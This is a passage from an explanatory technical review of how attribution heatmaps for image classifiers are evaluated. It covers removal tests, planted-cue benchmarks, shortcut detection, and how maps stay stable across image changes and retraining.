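*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias) in response to evidence that filling removed pixels with one fixed colour distorts the results. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, so that the edge of the hole is harder to detect. It doesn't retrain anything, so it tests the classifier actually in use. Computing the filler is the only step that adds time compared with an ordinary deletion curve.

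However, the filler now depends on the shape of the map. If a map's top pixels are scattered over the torso, the filler can restore most of them from the surrounding skin, and the score barely moves. If another map marks the same torso as a solid block, the filler turns the interior into a smooth patch, and the score may fall a lot. The second map would look more faithful even if both had identified the right region. Such smooth patches are also still unusual in photographs.

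### Training once on masked pictures

In F-Fidelity, short for fine-tuned fidelity, the experimenter trains a copy of the classifier a little further on pictures with random parts masked, then runs every attribution method's removal test on that copy. The masks don't come from any of the maps, so their shapes can't leak information from a map about the answer. Sharing one copy also means that one round of training replaces 25. But the copy has different weights from the original, so it may base its scores on different features.

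Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested a related kind of training in which the masks came from a rough map of the network's own activity, rather than being random as in F-Fidelity. They ranked 12 attribution methods separately for each test image, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

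With ordinary training, one removal score ranked attribution methods so inconsistently across photographs of cars (an alpha of only 0.07) that the best method for one car was almost no guide to the best for the next. Training on masked pictures, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, raised that alpha to 0.36 but lowered another score's alpha on the same photographs from 0.53 to 0.42. The average gain over all eight scores and five datasets was only about 0.07. Higher agreement also doesn't establish that the rankings are correct, since a score could put the twelve methods in the same wrong order every time.

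A service could avoid having to test a copy by deploying the classifier trained on masked pictures. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Gomez and Mouchère's combined training lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 76.6% to 73.9% and raised it on masked ones from 44.1% to 58.1%. On cars, accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than one percentage point. A moderation team might not accept even that loss to get heatmaps it can test.

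### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because attention masking blocks the chosen tiles without replacing them with filler. The masking happens inside the attention calculation, so nothing from those tiles reaches the rest of the network.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares attention masking with ordinary filler on breast MRI scans. The researchers used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 of them and kept 116 for testing. For each test scan they computed maps with seven attribution methods, then removed patches in steps of 5% under four procedures. The first two replaced patches with black or white filler, whose values were well outside the range of any test scan. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself as filler, and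 the fourth used attention masking. The scores below are areas under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes, and lower is better.

| Removal procedure | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black filler | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White filler | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

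With black filler, Grad-CAM is indistinguishable from a random ranking (the 95% confidence intervals overlap), but with attention masking it does far better than random. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the rows of the table, so nearly all the difference comes from the random ranking. Black squares lowered confidence quickly wherever they were placed, while masking random tiles lowered it much less. This is what one would expect if the black squares themselves caused much of the drop, rather than the loss of the evidence beneath them.

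The researchers write that fixed filler in general makes the methods look like random masking, but their figures support this only for black. Filling with the darkest value in the scan, which is also fixed, separates Grad-CAM from random masking almost as well as attention masking does, probably because dark areas are normal in an MRI scan. This is encouraging for anyone whose classifier has no attention to mask, although it may be hard to find a colour that looks equally normal in every everyday photograph.

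They also report that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the procedure, but the evidence for this is thin among the top methods. Gradient Attention Rollout, a version of attention rollout that adds class gradients, leads Grad-CAM by 0.001 with black filler, trails it slightly with the next two fillers, and ties with it under attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every case. The choice of filler affects the leading methods' margin over chance much more than it affects which one leads.

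Some methods, such as plain attention rollout, produce one map for all classes. Under attention masking, rollout scored 0.413 against Grad-CAM's 0.336. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its score to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a map for a specific class.

The study covers only one task and one network, and its 116 test scans are few once split into three classes. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and missed nearly half of the malignant cases. The researchers rightly reply that a map should be as faithful to a mediocre model as to a good one, but a stronger model might react differently to black squares. The study also reports two different attention-masking scores for one method, GMAR, with 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

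Attention masking needs access to the network's internals and works only on transformers, so it can't test a convolutional classifier or one that a platform rents. It removes whole tiles, so it can't separate a small logo from sky in the same tile. A transformer trained only on complete images may also respond unpredictably to missing tiles. A test is useful only if it can tell a method from noise, so better separation from random is a reason to prefer attention masking, but it doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is right.

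### Different scores for the same map

These metrics agree only moderately, which suggests that they don't all measure faithfulness. Wu and colleagues compared four common removal scores on ten attribution methods, three transformers and three datasets, and found an average correlation of 0.48 between the scores. Integrated Gradients ranked first on three of the scores and last on the fourth, which removes the least important pixels first.

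That last result may be consistent, even though it sounds like a contradiction. Gevaert and colleagues classify removal from the top as a test of a map's high values and removal from the bottom as a test of its low values. A map can pick out the logo correctly but put the sky, the sand and the torso in the wrong order. An engineer could use such a map to look for shortcuts, but not to decide what can safely be cropped.

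Wu and colleagues proposed a score, SaCo, that accounts for the size of the attributions. It sorts the pixels by attribution into groups, usually ten, and removes each group separately from the intact picture. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference in attribution if removing the higher-attribution group had at least as large an effect, and subtracts it if not. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences. For example, three groups might have invented attributions of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them might lower confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has a larger effect than the other two, which adds 2 and 4. The second has a smaller effect than the third despite its higher attribution, which subtracts 2. The score is $(2+4-2)/8 = 0.5$, where 1 is the best possible and random maps average 0.

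SaCo scored random maps near zero, which the older metrics did not. Its correlation with those metrics was only 0.18 to 0.22. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older metrics fail to measure faithfulness, though a low correlation alone can't show which metrics are wrong. SaCo still fills the removed regions with an average colour. Its results also depend on the number of groups. For example, the score for Transformer Attribution fell from 0.57 with five groups to 0.29 with twenty. And because SaCo removes one group at a time, it fails on the two-cue classifier from earlier, where either cue alone keeps the classifier's score at 1. A map that put the cues in different groups would get a perfect SaCo score of 1 whatever order it gave them, because no single removal changes the classifier's score and SaCo counts ties in the map's favour.

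According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues had already found that details such as filling with zeros or with noise greatly affect a metric's results. Gevaert and colleagues tested more metrics on eight datasets and likewise concluded that the metrics measure different properties. They also found that results from one dataset may not carry over to another, so they recommend a separate benchmark for each use. A platform therefore can't choose an attribution method just by checking which one scored best on ImageNet.

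### Testing on unlabelled uploads

A platform that wants to run its own benchmark has millions of uploads but few labels. The deletion test doesn't need labels if it tracks the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, which is how Gevaert and colleagues usually define it. Some versions track accuracy instead, which requires labels.

| Test | Labels needed? | Access needed | What it examines |
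|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter randomisation | No | Weights | Whether the method responds to this classifier's weights |
| Label randomisation | Yes, for training | Training data and design of the network | A second classifier trained on shuffled labels |
| Deletion and insertion | No, if scored by confidence | Scores only | The classifier in service, with filler |
| ROAR | Yes | Training data and many training runs | Newly trained classifiers |
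| ROAD | No, if scored by confidence | Scores only | The classifier in service, with smoother filler |
| F-Fidelity | Yes, for fine-tuning | Weights and some training data | A fine-tuned copy |
| Attention masking | No, if scored by confidence | Inside of a transformer | The classifier in service, without filler |
| SaCo | No | Scores only | The classifier in service, with filler |

A deletion curve in steps of 5% takes 21 runs of the classifier per image, far fewer than SHAP needs to produce a map, so an engineer can repeat the curve with two or three fillers and several random rankings. If a method beats the random rankings only when the filler is black, the result reflects how the classifier responds to black squares rather than how faithful the method is.

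The pixel-removal test works better for uploads flagged as explicit, because they contain evidence to remove and their scores can fall. A picture classified as harmless may stay that way whichever pixels are covered, in which case its curve is flat and every map gets the same mark. The pictures classified as harmless include the explicit ones that the classifier missed, and the engineer can't identify those without labels. She would most like to understand these missed pictures, but a good average over the flagged uploads doesn't show whether their maps are faithful.

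## Tests in which the right answer is known

A deletion curve is hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. Researchers have therefore built test cases in which they know what the classifier can use. Some alter the training data so that only one chosen cue predicts the label, some disconnect part of the image from the output, and some write the network's weights by hand.

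### Making the watermark matter

If an engineer adds a watermark to every explicit picture in a training set, the classifier may still ignore the watermark, because bare skin also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label.

The researchers first keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it to the opposite one, so a classifier that uses only the original content can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. When $r = 0.5$, that limit is 50%. They then add the watermark to every picture whose new label is positive. A classifier that gets 95% of 200 test pictures right must be relying on whether the watermark is there, unless it was lucky enough to match someone guessing 190 of 200 coin tosses correctly.

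A faithful map should now put all its attribution in the watermark's area, $W$. Zhou and colleagues measure the share that falls there:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in W}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

$W$ is the same area in pictures without a watermark, because the watermark's absence is also evidence. If a map's values are spread evenly, its share equals the fraction of the picture that $W$ covers.

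The researchers collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar species. They altered photographs with watermarks, blur, noise and changes of brightness or hue. They tested five attribution methods on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when that area covered 40% of the picture. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

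The methods often marked a watermark that was present, but missed the empty corner when the watermark's absence had decided the answer. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark by greying out a patch, but it can't add one. An attribution map for an upload classified as harmless may therefore not show that the classification depended on the absence of a logo.

SHAP also marked large watermarks better than small ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need help with the less visible cues.

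For some of these alterations, even a faithful map may not reach a share of 1. A network may have to compare a region with the rest of the picture to detect that it is unusually bright. A faithful map would then mark some of the rest, just as it would mark the patch of sea that corrects for glare in the earlier example. This is much less of a concern for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

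In a further experiment, the birds still partly predicted the label. With $r = 0.8$, a classifier that used only the birds could be at most 80% accurate. Dividing the accuracy of a near-perfect classifier by Shapley's rule then gives the watermark at least $1.5 - r = 0.7$ of the credit. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but its shares for the other alterations didn't follow this pattern. This experiment is weaker evidence than the main test, because the calculation divides up accuracy over many pictures, while a SHAP map divides up the classifier's score for a single picture.

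### Cutting pictures off from the output

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes DiFull, a test in which some pixels can't affect the score. DiFull puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid, runs the convolutional layers on each photograph separately, and gives each its own final classification layer. The score for the top-left photograph then doesn't depend on the other three, so any attribution outside that corner is a mistake, whatever the network has learned.

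The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same kind of object, such as a butterfly. A method that marks butterflies wherever they appear will mark both, although only one can have influenced the score.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for two ImageNet networks, using photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. They scored each map by the share of its positive attribution in the correct corner, so an evenly spread map would score 0.25. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect. This was almost guaranteed, because the slope of a class score with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. Single removal did well for much the same reason.

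Grad-CAM marked both butterflies, because it averages gradients into a single weight for each feature map, and that weight also applies in the disconnected corner. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, avoids the mistake. RISE also did badly. It covers random parts of the picture and credits whatever remains visible when the score is high, so disconnected pixels get credit when they are visible alongside useful ones.

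A perfect result on DiFull means rather little, because a map could put all its colour on the sky above the correct butterfly and still get full marks. Grad-CAM's failure is more informative because its cause is known, but an ordinary classifier pools evidence from the whole picture, so a second butterfly usually does contribute to the output. Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull might look artificial, but got similar results when they cut only some of the connections.

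On ordinary grids with nothing disconnected, Grad-CAM located the right photograph much better than Integrated Gradients did. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers computed both at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came largely from explaining only the end of the network, which is easier.

### A network with hand-written weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, warn that a perfectly accurate network may ignore some of the evidence its designers planted. They trained a network on just two pictures, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. It learned to classify both. It was still right every time when they showed it only the edge shapes, but with only the central shapes it was right half the time, which is guessing. A benchmark that expected maps to mark both shapes would have penalised a faithful map. (The main test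 by Zhou and colleagues largely escapes this problem, because it requires the attribution to stay inside the watermark's area but not to fill it.)

Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels, not counting the background. It is built from a small circuit that checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

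$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For $i = 4$, this gives 0 when $x$ is 4 and 1 when $x$ is 5 or more. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ leaves a circuit, $I_5$, that gives 1 only for the number 5. Three such circuits recognise a shade of orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big)$$

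The result is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels. Each orange pixel therefore raises the score for orange by the same amount, each pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and the background has no effect. This means the correct attribution is known for every pixel, including its sign.

A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. F1 combines the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels the map picks up. The table includes DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP that works inside the network.

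| Method | Passed with | Failed with |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | The true background colour as baseline | A black baseline |
| Single removal | The true background colour as filler | Black filler |
| LIME | Superpixels from SAM or Quickshift | Superpixels from Felzenszwalb's program |
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Positive or negative contributions scored alone |
| Grad-CAM | Positive contributions only, with a blurred answer key | Not scored on negative contributions, which it can't show |

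The background was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 in each colour channel. Using black as the baseline was a small error, but it made both Integrated Gradients and single removal fail. The background then differed from the baseline, so it could receive attribution. A beach photograph has no single background colour, so an engineer can't match the baseline to it, as the passing setting did.

Because the right answer was known, Zhang and colleagues could also check the removal tests from the previous section. They added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network may respond to filler. The correlation between each test's ranking of methods and the true ranking then fell, from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion test.

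Zhang and colleagues say that a failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every network of a given type, but a pass does not prove it. Even the failures may not carry over to trained classifiers. Changing the red value of an orange pixel from 255 to 254 switches this network's detector off completely, and few trained classifiers are likely to be so abrupt. Zhang and colleagues also did not test any transformers.

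### Shortcuts that heatmaps have revealed

A moderation team mostly wants to find cues that nobody planted. Researchers often call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was instead reading the questioner's face.

The best-known example in image classification also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 pictures. The two had almost the same average precision at recognising horses, 82% and 80% respectively. The network's heatmap, computed with LRP, marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heatmap marked the bottom left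 corner, which contained a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed that about 20% of the benchmark's horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Without the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". These edits make the case convincing because they show, without relying on LRP, that the tag affected the classifier's output.

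DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods on classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found that the classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. They also warned that good results on outside data aren't enough to rule out shortcuts, because X-rays from different hospitals may contain the same ones.

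*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extends the search for shortcuts to models that learn from images without labels, and uses LRP-based explanations to find them in many of these models. Developers build other applications on top of such models, so a classifier built that way could inherit a shortcut that did not come from its own training labels.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

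In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an engineer would find a shortcut without knowing beforehand what it was. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

They checked that each classifier used its shortcut by adding the cue to pictures that the classifier had put in other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of these pictures that the classifier then put in the planted class. A classifier counted as reliant if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue.

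The table gives their results for hand X-rays, where the classifier estimates bone age and the cue is the tag. All values are SSIM similarities. The first two columns compare a map with an answer key that marks only the tag. The last column compares a reliant classifier's maps with a normal classifier's maps for the same pictures.

| Method | Reliant classifier, tag present | Normal classifier, tag present | Reliant and normal classifiers compared, no tag |
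|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the classifier uses it (first column), but they also mark it to a fair degree when the classifier ignores it (second column). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A red patch on a logo is therefore poor evidence by itself that the classifier relies on the logo. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 100 suspicious logos are real shortcuts, and that a map marks 90% of the real ones and 50% of the others. It would mark 9 real shortcuts and 45 harmless logos, so only one in six marked logos would be a shortcut.

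The third column represents an engineer who has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps wouldn't alert her. That seems right for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely differ. The other three values are low and indicate only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. They are hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal classifiers, because SSIM also gives low values to unrelated noise. A simpler and stronger argument for the researchers' conclusion is that a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

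The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap can mark the background, but it can't show that the blur mattered rather than the grass.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had heard nothing about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the reliant classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The SmoothGrad median was also 3 among people who had been told about possible shortcuts. Only TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2.

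### Why both findings can be true

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues, suggesting that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The horse tag partly supports this, because nobody suspected it beforehand. But the tag was relatively easy to find, since it was visible, sat in one corner, and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who looks at 20 randomly chosen horse maps has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If a logo appears in one picture in a thousand, the chance is about 2%, and it takes roughly 3,000 maps to reach 95%. Looking only at flagged uploads should improve the odds, since a logo that raises scores will be more common among them.

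People can also overlook a shortcut that a heatmap marks. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of their neural network and missed that it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that software had added to make the pictures square. They found this only with SpRAy, their program for grouping similar heatmaps. Changing the borders then strongly affected the network's output. So Lapuschkin and colleagues, who provide some of the best evidence for heatmaps, also ran into the problem that Adebayo and colleagues describe. SpRAy makes the problem more manageable because a person needs to inspect only a few groups, but somebody still has to recognise what the heatmaps in a group have in common.

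Published successes, such as heatmaps that reveal a copyright tag, also can't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because a shortcut that every map misses usually goes unreported.

An engineer who already suspects the logo hardly needs a heatmap. She can paste the logo onto 1,000 uploads that scored below the threshold and count how many the classifier now flags, which is in effect a spurious score. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about pairs of pictures with and without a known artefact. Attribution maps work best on cues that engineers can test more directly. They are least dependable at suggesting cues that nobody has thought of, although that is their special value. They can still be worth looking at for that purpose if someone tests the suggestions and doesn't treat a clean set of maps as proof that there are no shortcuts.

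### Outlines drawn by experts

Medical researchers often treat a radiologist's outline of the disease as the right answer. They commonly score an attribution map by dividing the area it shares with the outline by the total area the two cover together. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, Grad-CAM generally matches radiologists' outlines better than other common attribution methods, but less well than a second group of radiologists does. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists is widest when the diseased area is small or irregularly shaped.

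Agreement with an outline of the object measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the outline records where a person finds the evidence. For the horse classifier, a faithful map marks the copyright tag and scores close to zero against an outline of the horse, while an unfaithful map that marked the horse would score very well. Zhou and colleagues draw the same conclusion about every test that relies on agreement with people.

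Poor agreement is just as ambiguous. On CheXpert, classifiers detect tubes, pacemakers and other devices very accurately, but Grad-CAM's maps overlap little with the outlines of those devices. The classifiers may be using something else in the picture, or they may be using the tubes, which are too thin for Grad-CAM's coarse grid to outline.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports Grad-CAM maps that marked both the lower lungs, where a doctor would look, and unwanted features. Gradient maps, which are finer, also picked out monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The researchers say only that these marks possibly represent shortcuts. This caution is right because nobody knows which features the models relied on in these X-rays, and the maps alone can't establish that.

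Once other evidence has shown that the maps are faithful, an object's outline can be used to test the classifier instead of the map. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with boxes around objects, dividing the average positive attribution outside each box by the average inside. The older classifier had higher ratios than the neural network for most classes, which agrees with the evidence from the edited pictures that it used tags.

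### From planted cues to natural ones

Suppose an attribution method finds a planted watermark in nine out of ten test classifiers. We can only conclude that it would also find a logo that affects a moderation classifier's predictions if the network, the cue and the person using the map are similar enough to those in the test.

The network is the easiest of these to deal with. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train models certain to use a known cue and check that their attribution method marks it. A moderation team could do this with its own type of network and its own pictures. It should also train a copy without the planted cue, because Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that the method may mark the logo even when the network doesn't rely on it. Whoever reads the maps shouldn't know what the team has planted, or the exercise tests only whether they can detect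 a shortcut they already know about.

The way a classifier uses a natural cue is harder to reproduce. In the main test by Zhou and colleagues, only the watermark predicts the label, whereas in real uploads a logo and bare skin may both predict it. A method can therefore pass a test with one planted cue and miss the same cue when the classifier can also use another, as the plain gradient and single removal did with the two-cue classifier.

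Planted cues also tend to be strong. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as reliant on a cue only if adding it changed the classifier's answer more than 85% of the time. A logo like the one in the first section's example, which contributes just 0.15, would probably fall well short of that, but it could still decide a borderline case.

The weakest assumption is that natural cues are similar in kind to planted ones. Researchers can plant only cues they can think of, and they favour cues with a definite place in the image because that area serves as the answer key. But a website might, for instance, compress all its images in a distinctive way that leaves faint traces in every pixel. A classifier could learn to recognise those traces, and a method that had passed every watermark test would have no particular region to mark. Nobody can check how typical watermarks are, because that would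 require a representative sample of unknown shortcuts.

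## What happens when images or models change

A test with a planted watermark covers one classifier and one set of pictures. After deployment, people crop, recompress and filter their pictures before uploading them, and the service eventually replaces the classifier. The attribution maps then change too. Some of these changes are correct because the classifier now uses different evidence, but others occur even though it treats the picture exactly as before.

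### When a map ought to change

The two-cue classifier from earlier, $f(s,w) = s + w - sw$, gives a score of 1 both to a beach with a swimmer and no logo and to an empty beach with the logo. The evidence is different in each image, so a faithful map has to highlight the swimmer's torso in the first and the corner with the logo in the second.

The opposite can happen with the classifier that measures a logo's contrast as $f = b - l$, the brightness of the panel minus that of the letters. Suppose the panel has a brightness of 0.8 and the letters 0, and a filter brightens the whole picture by 0.2. The score stays at 0.8, and the classifier responds to any further change as before, because its slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere. But under Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the panel's attribution rises from 0.8 to 1 and that of the letters falls from 0 to −0.2. A map that distinguishes positive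 from negative attributions would now mark the letters as evidence against the logo.

The score stayed the same in both examples, so the engineer can't tell from an unchanged prediction which kind of change she is looking at. An unchanged category is even less informative, since a score can fall from 0.91 to 0.81 and still count as explicit. She has to hide the same regions in both versions of the picture, using the same filler each time, and compare the effects on the score. In the earlier sand-painting example, hiding the logo lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.40, while hiding the torso barely changed it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after recompression the photograph scores 0.90, or 0.87 with the logo hidden and 0.35 with the torso hidden. Compression has smudged the logo and the classifier now relies on the torso, so the map should move there. If hiding the two regions had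 the same effects as before and the map moved anyway, the map would be wrong. It would also be wrong if it stayed on the logo after the classifier had switched to the torso, although its stability would look reassuring.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, distinguish continuity, which means that a map stays the same under small changes to the picture, from contrastivity, which means that it differs when the output differs. They trained networks with loss functions that pull pictures of the same class together inside the network. Compared with ordinary training, this made the maps more continuous but, overall, less contrastive. Maps can therefore become more stable while responding less to changes they should reflect.

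### Measuring stability on altered pictures

In the benchmark *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measured how much attribution maps change when the input image is altered. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it sideways by 20 pixels, made it 1.5 times as bright, added random noise or applied heavy JPEG compression.

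The maps from before and after the change were compared only if the network's top class stayed the same. This rule makes sense because a map explains a particular prediction and should change when the prediction does. But the two-cue classifier shows that a network can keep the same top class while relying on different evidence, so a low stability score may still partly reflect faithful changes in the maps.

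The benchmark averages three measures: structural similarity (SSIM), a comparison of the ranking of all the values, and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. GradientSHAP, one of the four methods tested, estimates SHAP values from gradients.

| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Ranking, ImageNet | Overlap, ImageNet | Average, ImageNet | Average, CIFAR-10 | Average, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
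| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

An overlap of 0.314 means that about 48 of the top 100 values are shared, and 0.060 means about 11 are. The benchmark rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relationship, and the published figures in the ranking column fit its formula for the average only if they are the rescaled ones. In that case, the correlations are weaker than they look, at about 0.21 for Integrated Gradients (published as 0.603) and 0.16 for LIME (published as 0.582). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar write that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.16.

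Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of dataset and network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse seven-by-seven grid absorbs local disturbances. The scoring method probably helps too. A faithful map should rotate with the picture, but the published formulas compare the two maps position by position without turning the second one back, so a detailed map loses points for correctly following the object. Grad-CAM's cells are 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift moves the object by less than one cell. The scoring method may also explain part of the finding that rotation and shifting disturb maps more than noise and brightening do (average scores of 0.497 and 0.557, respectively).

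The exact numbers deserve little weight. On average, the networks kept the same class for only 0.1% of shifted pictures, 0.8% of brightened ones and 1.0% of recompressed ones, but for 30.9% of rotated and 34.5% of noisy ones. Oddly, heavy noise preserved predictions over 30 times as often as recompression. The reported rates are also inconsistent. ImageNet pictures are said to have kept their class 63.3% of the time across all five alterations, but the highest rates reported for each alteration average 41%. For COCO, the researchers gave each network a new final layer and apparently didn't train it, so the network's predictions may be arbitrary. The ranking of the methods is plausible, since coarse maps have less detail to lose, but a difference as small as 0.457 versus 0.429 shouldn't be used to choose between them.

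### Crops, recompression and filters

The benchmark is weakest on the changes that matter most for uploads, because shifting, brightening and JPEG compression have the fewest usable pairs. Shifting resembles cropping, brightening resembles a photo filter, and JPEG compression happens whenever an app saves a smaller copy of a picture.

Cropping also differs from shifting because it doesn't leave a black strip along one edge. If an uploader crops out the logo, the evidence changes and the map should too. If she crops out only sky, the torso should stay red on the map, but it will be in a different place and fill more of the frame. A fair comparison would crop the original map to the same area and enlarge it before measuring similarity.

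Filters can remove evidence without covering anything. Multiplying brightness by 1.5 sets every pixel value of 170 or more to the maximum of 255, so a white logo on a pale cloud may vanish completely. If it does, a map that stops marking the logo is correct, and counting the change as instability would wrongly penalise the method.

### Training the same network twice

Retraining a deployed classifier gives it new weights even if the design and training data stay the same. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured how retraining affects attribution maps for chest X-rays. They trained the network Inception v3 twice to detect pneumothorax (air around a lung) and twice to detect pneumonia. For each condition, they compared the two networks' maps for the same X-rays, using eight attribution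 methods.

The maps from XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, agreed most, with an average SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad's agreed least, at 0.176 and 0.270. Agreement was usually lower between Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, and XRAI's averages fell to 0.487 and 0.754.

For comparison, Arun and colleagues trained pairs of networks to outline or box the disease directly, and these agreed at 0.976 and 0.802, respectively. This is a demanding standard, because all such networks learn to reproduce the same expert markings, while two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM gives low values to fine-grained noise, so part of SmoothGrad's poor result may come from the measure.

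XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets, which is more worrying. Even with all of the network's weights randomised, XRAI's maps resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Some of the agreement between XRAI's maps for different trained networks therefore probably comes from the X-ray rather than from anything both networks learned.

Two other medical studies found similar variation. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared glaucoma classifiers of the same design trained on different parts of the data. The median correlation between their maps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for two network designs and higher for two others. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports on chest X-ray networks that differed only in their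 random starting weights. The overlap between their maps' peaks and the regions experts marked varied substantially from run to run. The networks' accuracy also varied, which may explain some of the differences between their maps.

### Equally good predictions from different evidence

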